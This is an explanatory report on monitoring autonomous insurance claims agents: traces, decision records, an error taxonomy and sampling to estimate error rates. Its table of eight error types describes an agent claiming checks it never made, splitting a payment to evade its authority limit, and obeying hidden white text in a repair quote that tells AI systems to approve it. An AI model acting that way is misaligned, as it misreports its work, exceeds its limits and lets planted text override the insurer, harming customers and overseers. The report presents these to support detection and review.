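# Monitoring autonomous insurance agents in production: records, error rates, dashboards and alerts

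## What insurance agents do and why they need supervision in operation

In insurance software, an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as the claims system, without human input at each step. Insurers use agents to take in claims, check cover, calculate payments, read applications and answer customers' questions. Many agents only prepare work for an employee. Others make autonomous decisions, which take effect without a person approving them first. A customer can therefore file a claim and be paid or refused before any employee has seen it. Once such an agent is live, the insurer has to use records and checks on finished cases to find out whether its decisions are right, and send the wrong ones to someone who can correct them.

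### From first notice to payment or denial

A claim begins with the first notice of loss, the customer's report of a theft, leak, fire or other event. The insurer sorts the claim by urgency and difficulty (triage), then checks whether the policy was in force on the day, whether its wording covers or excludes this cause of damage, whether the event happened as the customer describes, and whether there is any sign of fraud. It also works out what it owes after applying the deductible (the part of each loss that the customer bears) and the policy's limits. The insurer then pays in full, pays in part or denies the claim with reasons, and a customer who disagrees can ask for another look or complain.

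*When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, published by the German insurer Allianz in November 2025, gives an example of agents moving through these steps. Allianz's system, Project Nemo, went live in Australia in July 2025 and handles claims for food that spoils when severe weather cuts the power. In the example, a customer in Adelaide loses AUD 250 worth of food in a 20-hour outage and files a claim online. A planner agent starts the work while a cyber agent monitors data security. A coverage agent checks that the policy covers spoiled food, a weather agent looks for a weather event that matches the claim, a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then summarises their findings for an employee, who makes the payment decision. Allianz says the process takes under five minutes from filing to this final human review.

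Any step can fail while the others work. Paying for a loss that the policy excludes is wrong even if the amount is right, and reading the policy correctly does not help Laura if the weather agent looks up the wrong suburb.

Agents also act outside claims. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants* reports that insurers are testing agents in underwriting, which means deciding whether to insure a risk and on what terms. These agents read a broker's submission, extract the facts about the risk, compare them with outside data and point out what is missing. The article also describes systems that can trigger payments, document requests and customer messages. In customer service, agents answer questions about cover and change policies, for example by adding a spouse. Service errors are easy to underrate because they may leave no claim to review. For example, a customer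 who is wrongly told that the policy does not cover a leak may never file one.

### Support, augment, automate

How much supervision a system needs depends largely on what happens to its output. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, has drafted a questionnaire for examiners that sorts AI systems on this basis. Under the definitions in NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a system that supports a decision gives a person information without suggesting what to do. One that augments a decision suggests an answer to the person who is deciding. One that automates a decision works without human intervention. An example of each:

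- Support: Swiss Re's ClaimsGenAI sorts the documents on a corporate claim and points handlers to possible irregularities, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*.
- Augment: Allianz's Insurance Copilot recommends, and the claims handler makes the final call, as Allianz describes it.
- Automate: the claims bot of the US insurer Lemonade pays some simple claims within seconds, with nobody in between.

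These classes are hard to separate in practice. A fraud warning is close to a suggestion, whatever its designers call it. People also tend to accept what software proposes (automation bias), and when a handler approves every recommendation after a glance, augmentation works almost like automation.

Forrester's *Agentic AI In Insurance* classes most agents now in production as augmenting, with early successes in claims intake, customer service and sorting underwriting submissions. This is an analyst firm's judgement, and Forrester gives no count. The available survey figures do not show whether it is right. PYMNTS cites NAIC surveys in which 88% of auto insurers and 70% of home insurers "use, plan to use, or plan to explore" AI, so the figures can include companies that have not started using it.

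### What three insurers disclose

The operating figures that follow are the companies' own claims, and their accounts cite no outside check on them.

In its November 2025 account of Project Nemo, Allianz says that an employee makes every payment decision and that payouts are "never automated". In a later page, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from March 2026, Allianz says that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers but does not mention a person approving payments. The design may have changed, or the second account may just be shorter. It matters for monitoring whether a person sees every file or only the doubtful ones. Allianz reports that processing of claims under AUD 500 fell from around seven days to less than one, but neither account gives the number of claims handled or an error rate. Allianz does say that management dashboards compare the AI's outputs with actual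 claim outcomes, which is a sensible check as long as those outcomes are more than the AI's own recommendations with an employee's sign-off.

Allianz says that it processed 49.7% of its pet insurance claims in Germany fully automatically in 2025, and that uncertain cases went to people. It does not say how many claims that was, whether the automated share includes denials, or how many of the decisions were wrong.

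Lemonade, which sells renters, home, pet and car insurance mostly through an app, goes further. In its *Form 10-K*, the annual report to US investors, for 2025, the company says that its claims bot, AI Jim, takes the first notice of loss 96% of the time and that roughly 55% of claims were automated, "resulting in instant or near-instant processing from start to finish". The bot passes claims that it has no authority to settle, or that raise concerns, to human specialists. A separate service bot handles over half of customer inquiries without a person. The company's description of its business puts its customers at about three million but does not give the number of claims behind these percentages.

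After a public dispute over its use of claim videos, Lemonade (2021) wrote that it had never let AI "auto-reject claims" and never would. Its 2025 annual report describes claims as "often paid or declined" through AI Jim within seconds. The two statements can both be true. According to a spokesperson quoted in Mind Matters (2021), the bot could reject a claim by applying rules, without artificial intelligence making the decision. This distinction matters less to customers and to anyone monitoring the bot than it did in the public argument. A refusal that no employee approved is an autonomous decision whether a language model or a fixed rule produced it, and a fixed rule can also give a wrong result if someone coded it badly or the bot feeds it a wrong date.

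Lemonade warns investors that it "may incorrectly pay or deny claims" if its AI performs badly. Companies write such warnings on legal advice, so this one is weak evidence that errors are common. Neither Lemonade's business description nor its discussion of AI risks includes an error rate.

AIG, a large US insurer of businesses, is a large-scale example of the augmenting class. Its tool AIG Assist helps underwriters work through submissions. At Lexington, the AIG company for risks that standard insurers tend to avoid, submissions have passed 370,000 and the goal is 500,000 by 2030, chief executive Peter Zaffino said in Insurance Journal's *AIG’s Zaffino* (2026). Reinsurance News reports his claim that one part of Lexington's property business quoted 30% more submissions and cut its time to quote by 55%. Zaffino describes agents that review and challenge underwriting observations and will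 eventually recommend them, while underwriters still make the decisions, with better information. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at AIG* reports his claim that data extraction has become more accurate. That measures how well the tool reads documents, but an underwriter can still accept a bad risk when the data is extracted perfectly.

So there is fairly good public information on speed and on the share of work automated, but almost none on how often the decisions are wrong. The insurers may well measure this internally, but an outsider cannot tell whether they do.

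### Why a test before launch is not enough

Before launch, an insurer normally runs the agent on past claims and compares its answers with the correct ones. This test is worth doing, but it covers only one version of the agent on one set of claims, and it can easily miss rare situations. Suppose one claim in every thousand is for a burst pipe in a flat that the owner rents out. A test on 500 past claims has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of including no such claim. An agent that decides 8,000 claims a month will handle about eight of them in that time.

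After launch, an agent's inputs change when a hailstorm brings in a month's worth of roof claims in two days, or when repair prices jump. The NAIC uses the term "model drift" for the decay in a model's performance as live data move away from its training data. People who run agents use "drift" more broadly, for any change over time in an agent's inputs, behaviour or accuracy, and much of it starts inside the company. For example, when an insurer rewrites its exclusion for water damage, the old and new wordings both stay in force for a year because policies renew on different dates. The agent now has to pick the version that applied on the day of the loss, which it never had to do in the launch test. A supplier may also replace the language model underneath the agent, and the same instructions then give somewhat different results. Tools change as well. A weather service might start returning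 an empty reply where it used to return an error message, and an agent could take the empty reply to mean that there was no storm and deny the claim.

An agent's mistakes can also affect more claims than a human handler's. A handler who misreads a clause gets only their own claims wrong, and the insurer has some chance of noticing because colleagues who read the clause correctly reach different decisions. An agent applies the same misreading to every claim that the clause touches, so the consistency that helps make automation attractive becomes a disadvantage. At 8,000 decisions a month, a fault that affects one decision in a hundred produces 80 wrong decisions, all wrong in the same direction, and there are no colleagues' decisions to reveal the error.

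An insurer cannot rely on customers to report an agent's errors. To dispute a denial, a customer has to suspect that it is wrong and think the money is worth the trouble, which it may not be for a small claim such as the food in a fridge. Customers who receive too much have no reason to write in. There seems to be no good public figure for how many wrong decisions on household claims go undisputed. An insurer that receives few complaints therefore cannot tell from them alone whether its agent is accurate or customers are leaving its errors undisputed.

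### A hypothetical insurer with 10,000 claims a month

A hypothetical household insurer illustrates the arithmetic of monitoring. It receives 10,000 small property claims a month and sends them all to its agent. The agent decides 8,000 alone, paying 7,200 and denying 800. It escalates the other 2,000, meaning it transfers them to a human reviewer with a proposed outcome for each. The reviewer can accept the proposal or override (change) it.

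In the NAIC's terms, the same agent automates 8,000 decisions and augments 2,000. Over a 30-day month, it makes about 240 payments and 27 denials a day that no employee has looked at. The insurer can get these counts from its own systems, but not the error rate, which is the share of a stated set of decisions that a review against a written standard finds wrong. Overrides on the 2,000 escalated claims are a poor guide to the error rate among the other 8,000, because the agent escalates the claims that are difficult for it or that it has no authority to settle.

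A flag or an alert can prompt a person to review an insurance agent's work. A flag concerns one case that somebody should check, such as a claim for a broken television where the photograph is dated before the policy began. An alert concerns the agent's work as a whole. It goes off when a measure across many cases has changed, or when something the insurer forbids outright has happened, such as a payment above the agent's authority. Vendors and insurers use the words loosely. Swiss Re reports 1,000 or more "alerts" from the first year of ClaimsGenAI, but these concern possible irregularities in particular claims, so they are flags by the definition used here.

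The hypothetical insurer needs both. Suppose the agent's denials rise from 800 to 1,120 in one month while the total it decides alone stays at 8,000, so the denial rate goes from 10% to 14%. Each of the 320 extra denials may look reasonable to someone who reads only that file, and there may be no flag on any of them. The cause could be innocent, such as a flood in a district where most policies exclude floods, or it could be the weather service returning empty replies. The insurer will not know which until someone checks a batch of the denied claims.

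## What to record about each decision and how to classify errors

To check a batch of denied claims, a reviewer needs two records of what the agent did on each one. A trace lists, in time order, every step, tool call and output in one piece of the agent's work, and engineers use it to find where something went wrong. A decision record is linked to that trace and contains the facts, policy wording, rule, outcome and reasons for one decision. A claims handler should be able to follow it without opening the trace.

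### A water-damage claim, step by step

Suppose the hose on a washing machine bursts and the water ruins a customer's kitchen floor. She sends the hypothetical insurer three photographs, a plumber's report and a repair quote for $1,850. Her policy has a $250 deductible, and the insurer lets the agent pay up to $2,500 on a claim without approval. The agent pays her $1,600 within a minute. The trace of its work has eleven steps:

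| Step | Parent | Operation | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | `invoke_agent` | The agent takes the claim and works on it until it closes |
| B | A | `chat` | The language model reads the claim form and asks for the policy and documents |
| C | A | `execute_tool` | The policy tool finds that cover was in force, under the 2025 wording |
| D | A | `execute_tool` | The document tool returns the text of the plumber's report and the quote |
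| E | A | `retrieval` | A search of the 2025 wording returns the clause on escape of water |
| F | A | `chat` | The model concludes that the policy covers the leak and passes $1,850 to the calculator |
| G | A | `execute_tool` | The calculator subtracts the deductible: $1,850 − $250 = $1,600 |
| H | A | `execute_tool` | The payment tool pays $1,600 |
| I | H | web request | The payment tool contacts the bank |
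| J | A | `chat` | The model writes the letter |
| K | A | `execute_tool` | The letter tool sends it |

Each row is a span, the record of one operation. According to the software vendor Future AGI, a span includes at least a name, a status, start and end times, its own identifier and that of its parent, the span it belongs under. The letters here stand in for the long codes that real systems use. All eleven spans also share one trace identifier, which the insurer's software uses to separate them from the spans of other claims the agent is handling at the same time. The software then follows the parent identifiers to rebuild the tree. Span I has H as its parent, so the request to the bank came from the payment tool. Timestamps alone could not show this, because an agent can run several tools at once.

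Every span in this trace ended without an error, but the payment is $400 too high. The quote has two items, $1,450 for the floor and $400 for a new washing machine. The clause covers the water damage but excludes the appliance that leaked, so the correct payment was $1,450 − $250 = $1,200. SigNoz's *AI Agent Observability with OpenTelemetry* warns that an agent's request can return successfully while the answer is wrong. A span's status shows only whether the software ran. To find the mistake, a reviewer needs the contents of the steps, above all the quote, the clause and the number the model passed to the calculator.

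### The OpenTelemetry conventions and their maturity

The operation names in the table, except for the web request, come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for telemetry, the data a running system emits about what it does. Common names help an insurer that buys its agent and monitoring software from different companies. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the same tree, with an `invoke_agent` span at the top and, below it, a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool use. SigNoz shows a real example from a demonstration agent that answers questions about basketball. The agent called the model, ran a calculation tool twice and called the model again. The last call took 18 of the request's 26 seconds.

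OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the fields that can be recorded for an agent's operations. An insurer should record the agent's version, the model requested and the model that generated the response. The two model names can differ, as in the document's examples, where the requested model is `gpt-4` and the response model is `gpt-4-0613`. A change in the response model's name may be the insurer's earliest evidence that a supplier has replaced the model, provided that the supplier changes the name when it changes the model.

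There is also a conversation identifier, which the monitoring vendor Honeycomb uses to group all the traces from one conversation. Claims need a similar identifier because work on them stops and starts. If the customer sends a missing photograph a week later, the agent may begin a new trace, and the shared identifier connects it to the old one.

The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes to the generative AI fields in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. For example, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.40 added the retrieval span. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that version 1.42.0 moved all the generative AI definitions out of the main collection into a separate one. The old page now contains only a notice (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) found that the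 new collection had no official release as of 21 August 2026 and still had the status "Development".

The current conventions therefore have no release number of their own that an insurer could write into a contract. The insurer can still use them, but it should record which dated copy its software follows and test its dashboards after each update. If a dashboard still searches for `gen_ai.system` after the software switches to `gen_ai.provider.name`, it will find nothing, and the agent will appear to have stopped working.

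OpenTelemetry wrote these conventions for agents of every kind, so an insurer has to add its own fields, such as the claim number and the policy clause. TinyFish argues that the agent fields identify which software ran but omit who authorised it to act and within what limits, which an auditor wants to know. This seems right, and the gap is serious for an agent that pays out money. Datadog reports that OpenTelemetry has approved a way to attach a field once and have it appear on every span in that part of the work. This would suit a claim number well, but the programming libraries still have to adopt it.

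What the insurer can record also depends on where it collects the data. Many companies send all their language model calls through one gateway, which is a convenient place to record them. But Wang, whose company sells such a gateway, points out that it cannot record tools the agent runs elsewhere. On the water claim, a gateway would record the three `chat` spans but could miss the payment.

### What goes into a decision record

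A few weeks after the payment, a reviewer checks the claim and finds the mistake. The decision record then looks like this:

| Field | Entry for the water-damage claim |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Claim number, policy number, trace identifier |
| Decision-maker and time | Claims agent, without human approval, 14 March, 10:42 |
| Versions | Agent 3.2; the exact model that answered; prompt 31; calculator 1.8; policy wording 2025 |
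| Evidence relied on | Plumber's report, page 1; quote, with $1,450 for the floor and $400 for the washing machine; three photographs |
| Rule applied | Clause 4.2, sudden escape of water; $250 deductible |
| Outcome and amount | Paid, $1,600 |
| Reason given | The full text of the letter as sent |
| Authority limit | $2,500 per claim, set by the head of claims on 1 February |
| Escalation | None; no escalation rule applied |
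| Later corrections | 2 April: clause 4.2 excludes the washing machine; correct amount $1,200; insurer will not ask for the $400 back |

The record should include the version of the prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the insurer gives the model, because a small change to them can change many decisions. Once the reviewer has found the washing machine error, the insurer can list every claim that the agent decided with prompt 31 and clause 4.2 and check them for the same error. Without version numbers, it would have to search by date, which is reliable only if it knows exactly when each change went live.

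The record should include the version of the policy wording, because two wordings can be in force at once. It should also include the agent's authority limit on the day of the decision. Otherwise, if the insurer lowers the limit to $2,000 in May, a $2,300 payment that was within the agent's authority in March could look like a breach.

The record should include evidence in enough detail to show where the decision could have gone wrong. If the record had contained only the total of $1,850, nobody could have found the error without opening the quote. It also helps to list documents the agent had but did not use, because ignoring a second plumber's report is a different mistake from never having received it.

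Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) lists what an insurer should be able to produce if an examiner asks about an AI system. It is an opinion piece by the chief executive of Voltaire, which sells software for writing claims letters, and it responds to an evaluation tool that regulators in 12 US states began to pilot in March 2026. Much of the list concerns the system as a whole, such as its intended use, its limits, its supplier and the tests it passed before launch. An insurer can record these details once per version and link each decision record to them.

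For letters, Coverager suggests keeping the claim information and policy documents the system had, the draft, the reviewer's changes and the final letter. The draft is easy to discard once the letter is sent, but it is the only evidence of what the software wrote before a person corrected it. An insurer that keeps only final letters will mistake its employees' corrections for the software's work.

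### Why the agent's reasons are not proof

Suppose the agent denies another water claim and writes that the plumber's report describes a slow leak, which the policy excludes. A reviewer can read the report to check whether that is a good reason to deny the claim, but cannot tell from the file whether it is why the agent denied it.

A language model writes an explanation as it writes everything else, by producing text that fits what came before. When the agent decides first and explains afterwards, the model produces a reason that fits the decision. That reason may not match what actually caused the decision, which could have been the word "mould" on the claim form. Some models write out their working before they answer. This is better evidence, because the working can affect the answer, but it can still leave out something that mattered. Wang notes that the agent spans in a trace can make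 it possible to reconstruct the path of execution but do not expose a model's private reasoning.

An insurer can test whether a stated reason affected the agent's decision by changing the evidence and rerunning the claim, with the payment and letter tools switched off. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so each version needs several runs. If the agent denies the claim in 18 of 20 runs with the plumber's sentence about the slow leak and in 17 of 20 without it, the sentence made little or no difference, even if the letter to the customer gave it as the reason. If removing the sentence cuts the denials from 18 to 3, it mattered a great deal, although something else in the file may have mattered too.

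This test is too slow to run on every claim. It also works only if the insurer kept the inputs and the supplier still offers the same model, so an insurer will probably want to save it for disputed denials and faults that affect many customers. In the decision record, the reason field should contain what the insurer told the customer, and it should not be labelled the cause.

### Missing logs, private data and altered records

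In its blog, OpenTelemetry points out that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting what happened. An insurer can tell these apart by counting decisions in both the claims system and the trace store. If the claims system contains 8,000 autonomous decisions for the month and the trace store contains 7,940 of them, 60 decisions have no trace. Those 60 are unlikely to be a random sample. For example, the recording software may have crashed on claims with very long documents, which could also be where the agent makes most of its mistakes.

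Traces may be missing because the system was set to keep only a sample. Engineers often do this on busy systems to save money, and a team that runs the insurer's website may apply the same setting to the agent without thinking about it. With a 10% sample, nine out of ten disputed denials would have no trace. Sampling also saves little money at this scale. If each trace takes up one megabyte, 10,000 claims a month produce only about 10 gigabytes.

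The insurer can ensure that every payment has a decision record by building the payment tool to pay only after the record is safely stored. A fault in the storage system would then stop payments. At 240 payments a day, spread evenly, an hour's outage would delay about ten, which seems acceptable for small property claims. A delay would be harder to accept for emergency payments to people who have had to leave their homes, so those might need a manual route.

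Deciding whether to record private data is harder. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the software captures no prompt content or tool arguments by default, because these can contain sensitive data. It records only data such as model names, durations and token counts (tokens are the short pieces of text by which suppliers charge). With this setting, the trace of the water claim would show that a document tool ran for two seconds and a model call ended normally. It would not include the $1,850 or the clause, so nobody could find the error from the trace.

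If the insurer switches content capture on, the trace store will contain names, addresses and photographs of people's homes. Household claims also contain medical information. A customer might mention that she slipped on the wet floor and broke her wrist, or that the damp has made her son's asthma worse. Software can remove such passages before storage, but it may remove evidence along with them. For example, an insurer might require a person to handle every claim that involves an injury. If the agent handles the broken wrist claim itself and the software deletes the sentence about the injury, a reviewer cannot see that the agent broke the rule.

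A reasonable compromise is to leave documents in the claims system, which already controls who may open them, and to put only their document numbers in the trace. The trace should still hold the short items that decide a claim, such as the amounts and the clause number. This arrangement slows investigation because the reviewer has to work in two systems, and it fails if somebody deletes or replaces a document before the review.

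Access and retention involve similar trade-offs. The insurer can let engineers see timings and errors, let claims reviewers see content, and log each time someone opens a file. But an engineer who needs the content to repair a fault then has to ask for it, which delays the repair. Keeping records longer helps if a customer disputes a denial a year later, but it also adds to what a thief could steal. Within whatever periods the law sets, the hypothetical insurer might keep full traces for two years and decision records for seven. In year three, it could still see which clause the agent applied and how much the agent paid, but it could no longer reconstruct how the agent reached its decision.

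People also have reasons to change records after the fact, especially once a dispute begins. A chain of fingerprints makes changes visible. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a record, and changing a single digit in the record gives a completely different code. The program calculates each new fingerprint from the new record together with the previous fingerprint:

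fingerprint 500 = hash(record 500, fingerprint 499)

If somebody changes the amount in record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. Someone who controls the whole store could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the insurer should regularly send the latest one to an outside party, such as its auditor.

This method is inflexible. Staff cannot overwrite a mistake and have to add a correction as a new entry, which is good practice anyway. Deleting a customer's data at the end of the retention period would break the chain, unless the insurer stores the personal data elsewhere and puts only its fingerprint in the chain. The method also protects only what the insurer recorded, so if the agent entered a wrong date in March, the wrong date stays in the chain.

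### Eight types of error

Reviewers need to use the same names for errors, or one will write "bad payout" where another writes "misread quote" for the same error, and nobody can count how often it occurs. The scheme below covers the main errors an insurance agent can make, with an example of each from water-damage claims.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The agent takes the date of the plumber's invoice for the date of the leak and concludes that cover had ended |
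| Wrong coverage reading | The agent pays for the washing machine that leaked, which the clause excludes |
| Wrong amount | The agent subtracts the deductible twice |
| Unsupported statement to a customer | The letter promises a hotel room that the policy does not cover |
| Failed or invented tool call | The document tool returns an empty page and the agent carries on as if there were no report; or the agent writes that it checked the photographs when it never opened them |
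| Missed escalation | The customer mentions an injury, which should send the claim to a person, and the agent settles it alone |
| Action outside authority | The agent pays a $4,000 claim in two parts of $2,000, although its limit is $2,500 per claim |
| Manipulation by text in a submitted document | A repair quote contains tiny white text telling AI systems to approve it in full, and the agent does |

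One mistake often leads to another. The washing machine error produced a wrong amount, so one reviewer might classify it as an amount error and another as a coverage error. The written standard should settle such cases, for instance by counting the earliest mistake and listing any later ones as consequences. By that rule, this was a coverage error. The calculator worked correctly with the number it received, so an engineer would waste time looking for a fault there.

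The trace is most useful for finding errors that leave no sign in the finished file. A letter that mentions a check of the photographs reads the same whether or not the agent made the check, but a reviewer can look for the matching `execute_tool` span. If the span is missing and the insurer is confident that its recording was working, the agent invented the check. For the $4,000 claim, the trace contains two successful payments, each within the limit. A rule that tests each payment separately would allow both, so the payment tool has to test the total paid on the claim.

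Manipulation is possible because a language model receives both the insurer's instructions and the customer's documents as text, and may follow a sentence in a document as if the insurer had written it. To investigate this, the insurer has to keep the original file, because a printout or summary of the quote would probably lose the white text. The scheme should count manipulation as an error only when the text affected what the agent did. A failed attempt is not an agent error, but it is still worth flagging on the claim because someone tried to cheat.

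An insurer should record blocked actions in the same way. SigNoz's basketball agent has a check that stops questions on other subjects, and the software writes each stop into the trace. An insurer can do the same when the payment tool rejects an amount above the limit. A rejected payment moves no money and harms no customer, but an agent that tries to exceed its limit forty times a month has a fault that somebody should repair.

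The conventions include an event that attaches a reviewer's or an automated grader's result to a trace, with a score, a label and an explanation. The label can hold the error type. Wang stresses that OpenTelemetry only carries the result, and that a person or another system still has to judge the decision.

### Wrong outcomes, faulty process and the direction of the error

An agent can reach the right outcome by a faulty process. Suppose it looks up the 2024 policy wording for a customer who has the 2025 wording, but the clause on burst hoses is the same in both. The customer gets the correct payment. Reviewers who check only outcomes will pass this claim, and the fault will stay hidden until the agent handles a claim on which the two wordings differ.

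An agent can also reach the wrong outcome even when it follows the correct procedure. Suppose a plumber reports a slow leak when the hose had burst, and the agent denies the claim. The insurer still owes the customer the money and should pay her once the plumber's error is discovered. But the agent may not need fixing, since a careful human handler with the same report would also have denied the claim.

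For this reason, a review form should have separate fields for outcome and process. The insurer needs the first to decide whether it has to put something right for the customer, and the second to decide whether to change the agent. The hypothetical insurer counts a process as faulty if the agent failed to use information that was in the file or that the procedure required it to request. Reviewers will sometimes disagree about this. One may think a plumber's vague report was enough, while another thinks the agent should have asked for more detail.

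For wrong outcomes, the form should also record whether the insurer overpaid or underpaid. Denying a valid claim counts as underpaying by the full amount owed. Customers rarely report overpayments, so the insurer has to find most of them through its own reviews.

### How serious an error is

A wrong date in a letter and a wrongly denied emergency repair each count as one error, so the insurer also needs a severity scale. The hypothetical insurer rates the harm to the customer, or to anyone else outside the company, as 1 (inconvenience), 2 (a loss that matters to the household, or an invasion of privacy) or 3 (serious financial loss, or danger to health or home). It then adds one point if it cannot undo the harm.

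| Error | Harm | Can the insurer undo it? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter gives the wrong date for the plumber's visit | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| The agent denies a valid $900 claim and the insurer pays a week later | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| A letter with the customer's medical details goes to a neighbour | 2 | No | 3 |
| The agent refuses to pay for drying out a flat, and a child with asthma lives with the mould for two months | 3 | No | 4 |

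The severity numbers only rank errors. Four wrong dates are not as bad as one sick child, so an average severity would be close to meaningless, and the insurer should count the errors at each level instead. An error's rating can also rise over time. A wrongly denied $900 claim is easy to fix in the first week, but after two months the customer may have borrowed the money at high interest or gone without a usable kitchen. The reviewer should rate the harm done by the time of the review and change the rating if more comes to light.

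Dollar amounts are a poor substitute for this scale, since $900 is a nuisance to some households and a month's food to others. The customer with the washing machine lost nothing when the insurer overpaid her by $400, but if it demands the money back in April, she may already have spent it, and the correction will harm her more than the mistake did. The hypothetical insurer lets her keep the money, rates the error 1, and records its own loss in a separate measure.

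### Leakage

Leakage is the difference between what an insurer paid on claims and what correct handling would have paid. People in claims departments often use the word only for overpayments, because that is the money they want to stop losing. By the definition here, underpayments count as well, with a minus sign. Take four reviewed claims, of which A is the washing machine claim:

| Claim | Paid | Correct amount | Difference |
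|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,600 | $1,200 | +$400 |
| B | $0 | $900 | −$900 |
| C | $1,300 | $800 | +$500 |
| D | $700 | $700 | $0 |
| Total | $3,600 | $3,600 | $0 |

Net leakage is zero, although the agent got three of the four claims wrong. It overpaid a total of $900 on claims A and C and underpaid claim B by $900. These errors cancel out in the net figure, but customer B is still owed $900. An insurer should therefore report overpayments and underpayments separately. Adding the two amounts without their signs gives the total size of the errors, which is $1,800 here.

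Relying on a net figure can also lead the insurer to make the agent worse. Suppose the insurer changes the prompt so that the agent stops overpaying on claims like A and C, but the new prompt also makes it deny another valid claim for $600. Net leakage on these claims goes from zero to −$1,500. A manager who thinks of leakage as money lost may well see this as a success, even though the total owed to customers has risen from $900 to $1,500.

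The correct amount is a judgement. Two experienced adjusters may price the same floor at $1,450 and $1,520, and the $70 difference shouldn't count as an error. The insurer can set a margin, say 5% or $50, whichever is larger, and ignore differences within it when counting errors. With a correct price of $1,450, the margin is $72.50, so both prices are acceptable. When measuring leakage, the insurer should still add up the small differences, because an agent that prices every such floor $60 too low stays within the margin on each claim but underpays by $60,000 over a thousand claims.

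## Estimating the error rate from reviewed cases

Once the hypothetical insurer has defined an error, it can count errors only among decisions that somebody has checked, because a wrong payment looks the same as a right one until a reviewer opens the file. The insurer therefore has to estimate the error rate of its 8,000 autonomous decisions a month from a sample, and a badly chosen sample can make the estimate wrong by a factor of five or more.

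### Why flagged and disputed cases give the wrong figure

The easiest files to review are those that have already drawn attention. Suppose the insurer's software flags 300 of the 8,000 decisions, and reviewers find 45 of the 300 wrong. The error rate among flagged decisions is 15%, but the rate among the other 7,700 can't be inferred from this. It could be 0.5% or 5%.

Disputes don't give a reliable error rate either. Suppose the agent denies claims from 800 customers, 40 of them dispute the decision, and 20 win. Those 20 wrong denials are 50% of the disputed denials and 2.5% of all denials. As an estimate of the error rate for all denials, 50% is probably far too high, while 2.5% is a minimum because it leaves out customers who were wrongly denied and gave up.

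Escalated claims have a different problem because the agent did not decide them alone. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) makes the point that when a system releases some answers and passes the rest to people, the error rate of the released answers has to come from answers the system would release. This matters whenever the insurer changes its escalation rules. If the agent starts deciding 8,500 claims alone instead of 8,000, last month's sample contains no claims like the extra 500.

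Flagged files are still worth reviewing because they will contain many of the errors the insurer needs to correct. But *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), on testing language models for code, treats finding failures and estimating how common they are as separate aims, and a sample that favours likely failures must be reweighted before it can give an error rate. The insurer can do this by reviewing all 300 flagged decisions and a random sample of the other 7,700, then applying the sample's error rate to all 7,700. If 2% of the sample is wrong, the month's total is about 45 flagged errors plus 154 unflagged ones, or 199 wrong decisions (2.5% of 8,000).

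### The review standard and the second reviewer

Reviewers need a written standard, or the error rate will depend on who reviews each case. The hypothetical insurer's standard covers the margin for repair prices, the definition of a faulty process, the documents the reviewer must read and the policy wording that applies. It also lets reviewers answer "cannot tell", because without that option a reviewer with a vague report from a plumber will tend to let the agent's decision stand. If reviewers find 4 errors in 200 payments and cannot tell on another 6, the insurer should report that between 2% and 5% of the sampled payments were wrong.

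Reviewers should also decide each claim before they see what the agent did, so that its answer does not influence theirs. At 20 minutes a file, 400 reviews take about 133 hours, which is most of one person's working month.

For a share of the files, a second reviewer should repeat the work without seeing the first verdict. Where the two differ, the insurer should settle the matter through a third person or a meeting, record the reason and keep both original verdicts. Reviewers often disagree. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents through 2,160 simulated airline and retail service conversations from the public benchmark tau2-bench, and two people independently labelled 120 of them. They agreed on 84% about whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but on only 65% about whether it had followed the company's written policy. After they met, narrowed the policy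 question to whether the final result complied and labelled the conversations again, their agreement on that question was 74%. The second labeller worked at the same organisation as the author, so people with no such connection might have agreed less.

Even these percentages can flatter the reviewers when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each call 4 of 200 payments wrong, but not the same 4. They agree on 192 payments, or 96%, without ever agreeing on an error. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, exposes this:

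kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance alone would produce 96.1% agreement here, so kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, is slightly below zero. In Im's test, kappa for the policy question was 0.31 even after the meeting.

Reviewers' mistakes also affect the measured error rate. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong decisions and wrongly object to 1% of correct ones. A true error rate of 2.6% will then appear as 3.3%. The wrong objections change the estimate more than the missed errors do, because nearly all the decisions are correct.

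### A sample of payments and a sample of denials

The hypothetical insurer can afford 400 reviews a month. It splits the 8,000 decisions into payments and denials and draws 200 at random from each, which statisticians call a stratified sample:

| Group | Decisions | Share of all decisions | Reviewed | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 7,200 | 0.9 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Denials | 800 | 0.1 | 200 | 16 | 8% |

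The reviewers found 20 errors in 400 files, but the agent's error rate is not 5%. Denials make up half the sample and only a tenth of the decisions, so the insurer has to weight each rate by the group's real share:

overall rate = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.6%

That is about 208 wrong decisions a month, of which 144 are payments and 64 are denials. Another random sample would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample:

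standard error = √(0.9² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 200 + 0.1² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 200) = 0.91%

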